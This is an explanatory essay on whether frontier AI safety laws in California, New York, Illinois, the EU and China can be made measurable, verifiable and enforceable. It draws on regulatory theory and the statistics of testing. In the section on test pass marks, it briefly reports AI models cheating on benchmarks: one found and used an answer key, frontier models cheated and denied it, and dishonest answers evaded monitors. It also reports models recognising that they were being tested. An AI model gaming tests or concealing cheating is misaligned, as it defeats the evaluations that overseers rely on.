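# Can AI safety rules be specific enough to enforce and verify?

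## The dispute over vague AI safety rules, and the laws at issue

AI safety laws put duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Typically a company must test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for managing the danger, and tell the government when something goes wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted laws of this kind since 2024. These laws use numbers to define who must comply, how fast a company must report and how large a fine can be, but not how safe a model has to be. Critics take that gap as a sign that nobody can apply the laws consistently. Defenders answer that a broad duty can still bind a company, and that numerical safety standards can be added as measurement improves.

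### Alexander and Krishnan

Two bloggers debated AI safety rules in late 2025. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety law would barely slow American companies. He summarized the requirements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball. The largest companies would publish a safety policy and their model spec (the internal document on what their models may and may not do). They could not punish employees who reported breaches of the safety policy. They would test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure, create biological weapons or otherwise cause mass casualties, and would tell the government about any that could. Alexander estimated that all this would cost around one percent as much as training a model. He expected safety advocates to ask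 next for outside audits and a way to verify where AI chips are.

Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He accepted most of Alexander's points but rejected the conclusion, partly because he could not tell which of the demands would do any good. He asked what red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, is meant to achieve. He also asked how anyone measures hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact), sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) or bias. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, he wondered whether a test detects added danger or only a general advance in capability. A model that knows more chemistry will do better on almost any chemistry test, including one meant to detect weapons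 risk. Finally, he asked whether government demands to observe how companies use chips would mean hardware locks.

Krishnan granted that many of the ideas were sensible in isolation but found them "extremely amorphous". By default, he opposes a regulation unless it is "highly specific and ROI [return on investment] is directly visible", because the alternative is "an invisible graveyard". He also feared a ratchet, in which common-sense guardrails create an apparatus that then expands.

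He still supports some of what he questioned: transparency requirements, whistleblower protection (though he is unsure what employees would blow the whistle on) and red-teaming before release. His support for red-teaming is in some tension with his question about what it is for, but one can coherently want companies to do something and doubt that a statute can define it. He regards hallucination and sycophancy as ordinary engineering problems that a company has to solve anyway to have a good product. He conceded that most of the proposals then under consideration did not yet seem to do the damage he feared.

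Alexander also conceded some points. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires institutions that use AI in decisions about people to assess every year whether it might cause "algorithmic discrimination", which Alexander called a poorly defined concept. He expected some small organisations to avoid AI altogether, some startups to fail early, and the big companies with the best lawyers to win some markets. He admitted that these effects are hard to measure. He classed the Colorado law as AI ethics, and reserved "AI safety" for laws about catastrophes and hostile superintelligence.

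Both men therefore accept that a vague law can do hidden harm, but they disagree about whether laws for frontier developers resemble Colorado's. Krishnan's list mixes questions about SB 53 with questions about other laws and proposals. SB 53 contains no duty on hallucination, sycophancy, bias or chips. His questions about red-teaming and CBRN are relevant to SB 53, because it requires a large developer to describe how it assesses its models for catastrophic capabilities. Alexander's list is also imprecise, since SB 53 as enacted does not require developers to publish a model spec.

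### Two meanings of "graveyard"

In arguments about drug approval, the "invisible graveyard" refers to patients who died waiting for a medicine that the regulator had not yet cleared. For AI, it refers to useful products that never appear and companies that nobody founds. People who complain about vague laws often have a different graveyard in mind, one of "dead letters", which are requirements that stay on the books while nobody enforces them.

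Laws that have become dead letters are fairly easy to look for. A researcher can count investigations, information requests, fines and staff, and compare them with the number of companies and the years the law has been in force. A low count is still ambiguous, since it may mean that everyone complies. A law's unseen losses leave no comparable record. To estimate them, a researcher has to work out what would have happened without the law, perhaps by studying firms just below a size threshold, or products that a company launched in one country and held back from another. Any such comparison is open to dispute, because the firms or countries may also differ in other ways.

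A law can go unenforced and still keep products off the market, because a cautious legal department may obey a vague law that no prosecutor would ever take to court. Alexander's account of Colorado describes fear of the law and mentions no fines. The remedies for these two faults can also conflict. More inspectors will get an unenforced law enforced, but if its requirements are badly written, they will also add to the unseen loss of products that never reach the market.

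### Measurable, verifiable, enforceable

People call a rule "vague" for several different defects, which an example from traffic law helps distinguish. A speed limit of 50 km/h is measurable because it has a quantity (speed), a way of measuring it (a calibrated radar gun) and a pass mark (50), so two competent officers will get the same answer. It is verifiable because an officer can check compliance from the roadside without taking the driver's word. It is enforceable because the reading supports a finding of breach that will survive a challenge in court.

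A requirement to "drive safely" can be enforced even though it can't be measured. Two officers could watch the same car overtake and disagree about whether it was safe, but courts still convict people of careless driving by asking afterwards what a competent driver would have done. Outsiders can check the facts from witnesses and skid marks. Strictly speaking, "drive safely" is a principle rather than a rule, because courts decide case by case what it requires. The drafter of a rule, such as a speed limit, fixes its content in advance.

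A rule can also have some of these properties without the others. If the law capped a driver's average speed over a year and the only record was the driver's own logbook, the limit would be perfectly measurable but hardly verifiable. With a camera on every corner and no penalty, a limit would be verifiable and unenforceable. A numerical limit also guarantees less than it seems to, because speed is only a proxy for danger, and a driver doing 48 in thick fog is dangerous but within the limit.

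Krishnan's question "how do you measure" is a more serious objection to outcome duties than to process duties. An outcome duty requires a company to reach a stated result, such as an error rate below some ceiling, and there is effectively no such duty without an agreed way to measure that result. A process duty requires a company to do or publish something whatever the result. If a developer must post a safety plan on its website, for example, anyone can check whether it has, but the developer can comply fully without anyone learning how safe the model is.

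### The state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill much narrower and "very light-touch". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

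The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form does not count. The thresholds describe a hypothetical disaster, and testers have no instrument for determining whether a model carries a "foreseeable and material" risk of causing one.

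A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, by default every three months. Employees who work on these risks are protected if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

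A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the Attorney General can bring. Because the company writes the framework, it decides much of what the law requires of it. A precise promise, such as to run a named test before release and withhold the model if it scores above a certain level, gives the Attorney General something to prove. General language leaves very little to prove, so it lowers the company's risk of penalties.

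SB 53 is deliberately open-ended. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma in which regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting too long leaves society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies the means to verify it. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute also argues, in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. This fairly explains why the law has no numerical safety standards yet, but the approach depends on somebody using the evidence. California's Department of Technology will have an early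 opportunity to do so, as it must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. Among other things, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers.

When New York governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she attached a memorandum that raised the critics' objection. It said the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's definitions and list of ten topics almost word for word, except that a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each one. California's model is an odd remedy for a lack of specificity, because it leaves the specifics to the companies. A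 new office within the Department of Financial Services may add more specifics, since it has the power to write regulations under the act. The office charges large developers for its costs.

Illinois went further on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit. In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework and the law's other duties, so a company with a weak framework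 could pass. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against. Alexander had named audits as a likely next demand, and a reader who shares Krishnan's fear of the ratchet can point to this law.

An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). After the Illinois vote, the firm judged in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states had set a national standard in practice, because developers deploy the same models everywhere.

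### The EU AI Act

The EU's law covers far more than frontier models, but its chapter on general-purpose models is the counterpart to the American statutes. Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some providers of openly released models are exempt from the documentation duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate other models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains.

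Those heavier duties are in Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The quoted phrase works more like a principle than the technical specification it resembles, because its content depends on what the state of the art is.

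The EU AI Act allows the detail to be set outside its own text. Under Article 53, a provider can rely on an approved code of practice until a European technical standard appears. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission may also prescribe measurement methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". That power is aimed at figures such as training compute and energy use, which are much easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

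| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
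| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

In all three states the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Lawmakers postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose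 models on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. A request for information is not a finding of breach. Still, the AI Office sent the requests three weeks after the powers took effect, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

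## Choosing how specific a rule should be and who supplies the detail

Anyone drafting an AI safety law has to decide how much detail to fix in advance and how much to leave to companies, regulators and courts. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992), treats this as a choice about when to pay for working out what the law requires. A rule is expensive to write, because the lawmaker has to research the right answer before anyone has acted, but it is cheap to apply. A principle (which Kaplow, like many American lawyers, calls a "standard") is cheap to write, but every company has to work out what it means for its own plans, and a court may have to work it out again afterwards. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends largely on how often people will apply the law.

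Suppose, for example, that a rule takes 10 units of effort to write and 0.1 each time someone applies it, while a principle takes 1 to write and 0.5 each time. After *n* cases, the rule has taken 10 + 0.1*n* units and the principle 1 + 0.5*n*. The totals are equal at *n* = 22.5, so the principle takes less effort overall for up to 22 cases and the rule takes less from the 23rd onwards. Drivers and police apply a speed limit millions of times, which is far past that point.

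A detailed law for frontier developers may not be worth writing. If it covers five companies and each makes two major releases a year, it applies to ten cases a year and takes two and a quarter years to break even. If the technology changes so fast that the regulator has to rewrite the rule every year, the rule never breaks even.

| Total cost over five years | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases a year, rule written once | 15 | 26 |
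| 10 cases a year, rule rewritten every year | 55 | 26 |
| 50 cases a year, rule rewritten every year | 75 | 126 |

At 50 cases a year, the rule is the better choice even if it is rewritten annually. A handful of companies could easily generate 50, because lawsuits are only a small part of the count. A case also arises each time a company's lawyers must work out what the law requires before clearing an update or a change to a safeguard. So the small number of regulated companies is a weaker argument for principles than it first appears.

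The arithmetic leaves out the harm from getting the law wrong. An outdated rule that lets a dangerous model through could do damage far exceeding the expense of drafting. With principles, courts may settle what the law requires only after a company has acted. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily learn beforehand what it requires. Other drivers can learn from one conviction for careless driving, but a ruling on what "reasonable care" meant would come too late to prevent the catastrophe that led to it. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by reviewing companies' plans before release, but it needs the staff to do so.

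### Three kinds of precision

"Specific" can mean several things. Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), distinguishes three qualities of a precise rule. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much effort. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted.

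Diver's example is a law on when airline pilots must stop flying. The lawmaker wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of replacing them. One draft bars everyone over 60. It is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds many fit pilots and may let some unfit younger ones keep flying. A second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which matches the purpose well, but examiners will disagree about who that is. A third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use.

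Fixing one of these drafts tends to bring back the faults of another. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 is vague again. An exemption for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but has little to do with flying. Diver thinks that listing factors such as age, alertness and experience in the "unreasonable risk" version adds little clarity unless the drafter also says how to weigh them.

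The AI laws contain similar rules. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations works like the age limit. SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" works like "unreasonable risk", and its ten topics for a safety framework work like the list of factors, since a company learns what it must discuss but not what answer would be good enough. Krishnan is asking mainly for transparency when he asks for "highly specific" rules, and for something closer to congruence when he asks for a visible return. Diver's pilot example suggests that a drafter will sometimes have to give up some transparency to get more congruence, or the reverse.

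Diver also sketches a way to measure the three qualities. A researcher would give hypothetical cases to a sample of people who must apply the rule, then record how often they agree with one another (transparency), how often they reach the lawmaker's preferred answer (congruence) and how long they take (accessibility). Diver considers these measures expensive proxies at best. For an AI law that regulates few companies, though, such a trial need not cost much. A regulator could send a draft and ten hypothetical models to a few dozen lawyers and evaluators and see how much their answers differ.

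### Whether detail makes inspectors agree

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) tested whether detailed rules lead to more consistent enforcement by studying nursing-home inspectors. Critics of vague laws usually assume that they do, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite believed it too when they began. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad requirements for nursing homes, such as a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. In the United States, the federal list exceeded 500 requirements by 1986, and most inspectors also checked state rules, which brought their total to over a thousand.

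The Australian study covered 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. In each, an experienced nurse did her own inspection alongside the official team of two or three, and neither side could discuss its ratings until both had finished. They rated every requirement as met, needing action or needing urgent action. On "homelike environment", which the Braithwaites had thought hopelessly subjective, the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes before discussing their ratings and 94% afterwards. For a home's total score, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency.

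Earlier American studies had found much less agreement. In a Wisconsin project, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes, on average about a month apart. Between them they recorded 437 deficiencies and agreed on 8%. In Tennessee, where the two visits were a day apart, the second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. In the American study with the most agreement, two teams inspected 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts at the same time, and 58% of the deficiencies were cited by both.

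The Braithwaites and their colleagues watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. Nobody can check a thousand rules in one visit, so American inspectors formed an overall impression of a home and then looked for a rule number to attach to each problem. One admitted that they might find no suitable rule and "have to mush it in". Another team marked every dietary rule as met because the dietary problems looked too serious to check in the time available. A dietician returned two weeks later and found many were not met. Inspectors therefore had more discretion under the long rulebook, because they could choose which rules to use. Australian teams could discuss all 31 requirements one by one and had to explain every rating to the home's managers.

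Some of the gap between the countries comes from how the researchers counted. The American figures count agreement only among the breaches that inspectors cited, while the Australian figures count every rating, including "met". Suppose two teams check 100 rules and each finds 10 breaches, five of which are the same. The teams agree on 90% of their ratings, but on only five of the 15 breaches that either found, which is 33%. The Braithwaites checked that easy passes did not explain their result. Fewer than half the homes met 12 of the 31 requirements, and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. This supports the Australian figures but does not make the American ones comparable. The Braithwaites concede that all the studies were small and flawed, and that their hypothesis "may simply not be true". They also suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would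 disagree a good deal.

Inspectors can also agree and be wrong. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the initial Australian visits consistently missed. The Braithwaites describe the Australian process as reliable at finding problems that a shallow inspection can expose.

That weakness is serious for anyone who hopes to copy the Australian approach for AI. An evaluator may find a dangerous capability only by searching for it, as with a medication error, whereas a drab lounge is easy to see. The Australian inspectors also had advantages that AI evaluators lack. They could ask residents how they were treated, they shared a profession with many of the people they inspected, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on the requirements.

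The study's warning about the number of rules is easier to apply elsewhere. American nursing-home law was both more precise and far longer than Australia's, so the comparison cannot show whether precision or length caused the problems. Kaplow treats when a law gets its content and how complex that content is as separate choices. A drafter could write a dozen precise rules for AI developers and still avoid the problems of having a thousand.

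The same gap between text and practice limits schemes that score national AI laws. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for seven countries and the EU. It scores a country's whole collection of laws, strategies and guidance against ordered criteria and ties each score to a particular provision. This helps separate detail from legal force, since voluntary guidance can describe a practice more fully than a statute and still carry no penalty. But the framework deliberately measures only what a policy provides on paper, not whether anyone enforces it, so America's nursing-home rules would probably have scored well for detail however they were enforced.

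### Duties about results, steps and plans

A drafter also has to decide whether a duty should cover outcomes, processes or management. In restaurant food safety, for example, an outcome duty might limit the bacteria in each gram of food served. A process duty might require staff to record the fridge temperature twice a day. A management-based duty would require the restaurant to identify the hazards in its own kitchen, write a plan for controlling them and follow it.

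This choice is separate from the choice between rules and principles, although people often confuse the two. "Food must be safe" and the bacteria limit are both outcome duties, but the first is a principle and the second is a rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that some scholars treat "outcome-based", "management-based" and "principle-based" regulation as near synonyms, while others see real differences. One of the paper's examples, a possible rule that developers must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, shows why the differences matter. An inspector could easily check that an evaluation took place, but the rule doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous or how hard the company has to look for them.

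An outcome duty gives companies the most freedom over methods, but nobody can set a limit on catastrophes by counting them. Management-based duties draw on what the company knows about its own product, but they require a regulator with enough expertise to recognise a poor plan. SB 53 is largely management-based, because its central requirement is the safety framework.

A law can combine these forms. For example, it could leave the plan to the company but set a deadline for giving an outside tester access to the model.

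### How specific, and at which level

Schuett and colleagues offer drafters two sets of questions. The first is for setting an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. These questions cover how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how far their interests match the public's. The second set helps drafters decide who should supply the detail by comparing the expertise, speed and incentives of legislatures, regulators and standards bodies.

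A drafter should answer these questions for each requirement separately, since one law can sensibly contain both firm numbers and broad duties. Schuett and colleagues apply them to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. Their answers vary a good deal:

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Rather abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
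| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Rather abstract, even in technical standards | The science is young and methods differ between models |
| Reporting to governments and the public | Quite specific | The relevant information is fairly clear, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In the middle | Security experts know a lot, but attacks on AI are still developing |
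| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Relatively specific for ordinary software flaws | Established bug-bounty programmes offer a model |

The other four practices are labelling AI-generated material, research on AI's risks, monitoring for misuse, and controls on training data.

They recommend that lawmakers start mainly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies comply, and urgently build up the government's expertise. They expect the law to become more rule-based over time. This advice rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that companies' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

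Close oversight is more important than its place in the middle of the list suggests. The framework implies that companies whose interests diverge from the public's need either specific rules or considerable supervision, so a government that adopts the principles but neglects the supervision provides neither. The EU's small evaluation unit, for example, has to oversee every systemic-risk model on the European market.

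Their judgement that evaluation was "more art than science" dates from 2024. A drafter who thinks testing has since matured can use the same questions to argue for firmer rules. But laws can also become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still seemed too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulators moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues point out an important difference: early nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than the industry did, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

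### Who fills in the detail

Legislatures have the strongest democratic mandate but usually take the longest to correct a mistake. They are best suited to setting details that go out of date slowly, such as reporting deadlines, maximum fines and revenue thresholds, which are the numbers that appear in the American state laws.

A regulator can often revise its requirements faster, and it routinely collects information from companies. But it may lack technical staff. If the public blames it for accidents but never for products that fail to appear, it also has a reason to be too cautious, which can lead to Krishnan's invisible graveyard.

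Standards bodies bring together engineers from many organisations, but they work slowly because they need consensus, and industry may dominate their committees. A legislature or regulator can limit this risk by keeping the power to decide whether meeting a technical standard counts as meeting the law.

The company that develops a model usually knows the most about it. Schuett and colleagues give the example of elicitation, or drawing out abilities that a model has but does not readily show, for instance by giving it software tools or training it a little further. The best technique can vary between models, and the developer's staff are best placed to find it, but they also have the clearest reason to stop looking early.

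The EU AI Act shows what can happen when the detail arrives late. For high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act sets out broad duties, such as risk management and human oversight. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these duties into "harmonised standards", and regulators presume that a company following one has complied with the corresponding part of the law. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, so companies faced the prospect of having to meet them without the standards that were meant to explain them.

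Lawmakers responded by postponing the main group of duties by 16 months and those for AI built into regulated products by a year. The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for the delay, though it was also trying to reduce the burden on business more generally. In August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues still said that the Act's operation depended on completing the technical standards.

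The Act's duties for general-purpose models also lacked a harmonised standard, but they took effect on schedule, and companies could rely on the code of practice until a standard was ready. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and others, and it came out about ten weeks late but before the duties took effect. The contrast suggests that lawmakers can safely leave detail to a slow body if they also say what applies in the meantime, so that a missed deadline doesn't in effect postpone the law.

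Drafting can be slow through no fault of the committee. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine four common proposals: mandatory disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that the more concrete a proposal becomes, the more it exposes conflicts between its goals. Almost everyone can support safe, fair, private and accurate AI while those words remain undefined. But fairness has several technical definitions, some of which are in tension, so whoever writes the test has to choose between them. Licensing may keep out careless developers but also protect incumbents from competition. Even a law meant only to prevent catastrophes has this problem, because publishing a company's safeguards in detail helps outsiders to check them and attackers to get round them.

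Guha and colleagues also warn of a simpler failure, in which a requirement poorly matches the harm it is meant to prevent. For instance, they doubt that anyone can reliably watermark AI-generated text, so a law that depended on watermarks might achieve little. Writing out the exact requirement is a good way to discover such a mismatch before the law binds anyone.

Their argument gives some support to Krishnan's demand for specificity, because vague wording can hide both a bad fit and an unresolved disagreement. It also helps explain why legislatures so often decline to be that specific, since a bill that settles every conflict may lose the votes it needs to pass. Whoever supplies the detail then has to settle those conflicts. If that is a technical committee, its engineers may end up choosing between definitions of fairness, a political decision that the legislature avoided.

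## Turning a safety property into a test with a pass mark

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) uses a children's toy that runs on an AI chatbot as a thought experiment about AI testing. Suppose a regulator wants such a toy to meet a numerical standard for refusing dangerous requests. The regulator has to define a dangerous request, choose the situations in which the toy must refuse, decide how to score its answers and set a pass mark. The regulator must also specify how certain the result has to be and who may see the questions beforehand.

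Under this definition, two competent testers could disagree about whether the toy should help a child write a play about bomb-making. The definition also has to cover harmless requests, because otherwise a toy that refuses everything would get full marks.

A flaw in the choice of situations can go unnoticed. In Stanovsky and colleagues' sample test, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no harmless one does. A model could pass by refusing any request with "help" in it, and it would then answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". Small changes in wording can also change a score. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested for sycophancy, the result shifted by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

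Scoring by hand is slow, so testers often use keyword lists or a second AI model as the grader, but both can be fooled. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Panfilov and colleagues in which frontier models gave dishonest answers that got past every automated monitor tested. A model can also score well without having the property being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a web-research test called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. The UK institute later tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

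A pass mark is partly a judgement about how much harm to accept. If children send AI toys a million requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, toys that refuse 95% of the dangerous requests will still answer 50 a day. That may be tolerable if the worst answers are rude jokes, but not if they are instructions for making explosives.

### How many trials a limit needs

If a model fails in a share *p* of trials, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* trials with no failures, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 1,000 trials with no failures show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000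 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

A strict test will also reject many good models. A model that fails once in 20,000 occasions fails half as often as a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A drafter who wants such models to pass has to allow a few failures and require more trials.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 questions are much closer to 300 trials than to 30,000. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company said it withheld the full results because the tests were many similar variants of three scenarios, and because the model had often said that it recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

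The result also applies only to the kind of situation the tester drew the trials from. Stanovsky and colleagues contrast this with crash tests. Engineers can infer from physics that a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them in a similar crash at a lower speed, so one test covers many untested crashes. They argue that deep learning has no comparable theory, and so that it is impossible to know whether a test of any size indicates future behaviour.

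That goes too far, because a random sample of real conversations would give a fair estimate of how often the toy fails in them, just as a pollster can estimate a vote without a theory of why people vote as they do. But dangerous requests are rare, so a random sample contains few of them, and people may start using the toy differently next month. Someone who wants the toy to fail will also choose the wording most likely to work. Testers therefore have to write many of the questions themselves, and the 3/*n* bound then applies to those questions.

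### Who may see the questions

Publishing the questions lets anyone repeat the test, but also lets developers train their models on them. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous to publish. The NeurIPS paper proposes three levels of disclosure for safety claims in research presented at that conference, one of the largest in machine learning. By default, researchers would publish everything needed to rerun a test. If that would create a serious risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors would see the material instead. If even they could not see it, the researchers could describe the result but not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

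A regulator could adopt the same scale and give the weakest evidence the least legal weight. It would also need to know what was in the training data. According to the same paper, a 2025 index of company transparency found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with test data. A fixed set of questions therefore loses value each time someone uses it, and the regulator has to keep paying for new ones.

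### China's numeric standard

China has already written a safety standard full of numbers. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. Companies that offer generative AI to the public were to assess themselves against it and submit a report when they registered their services. The government then issued a national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Also known as GB/T 45654-2025, it took effect on 1 November 2025. Both versions have the same figures for testing a model's answers:

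| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Willingness to answer legitimate questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks include inciting subversion of state power, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement and, for services such as medical information, answers that are merely unhelpful. The company can write the questions itself and should update them every month.

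The numbers are less binding than the table suggests. In the 2025 version, only the 90% mark is in the main text. The sizes of the question banks and samples, and the refusal rates, are in an appendix headed "for reference". The main text only requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Under the 2024 version, a company that missed some requirements could report that it had "partially met" the standard and explain how it planned to meet the rest. The 2025 version's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

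If a regulator did enforce the refusal test strictly, a model would pass by refusing at least 285 of 300 questions. Because 300 is a small sample, luck has a large effect on whether a model near the limit passes. The right-hand column below shows a tougher mark of 292, which a model with a true refusal rate below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of reaching.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing at 285 of 300 | Chance of passing at 292 of 300 |
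|---|---|---|
| 94% | 28% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 57% | 3% |
| 96% | 85% | 15% |
| 98% | Over 99% | 85% |

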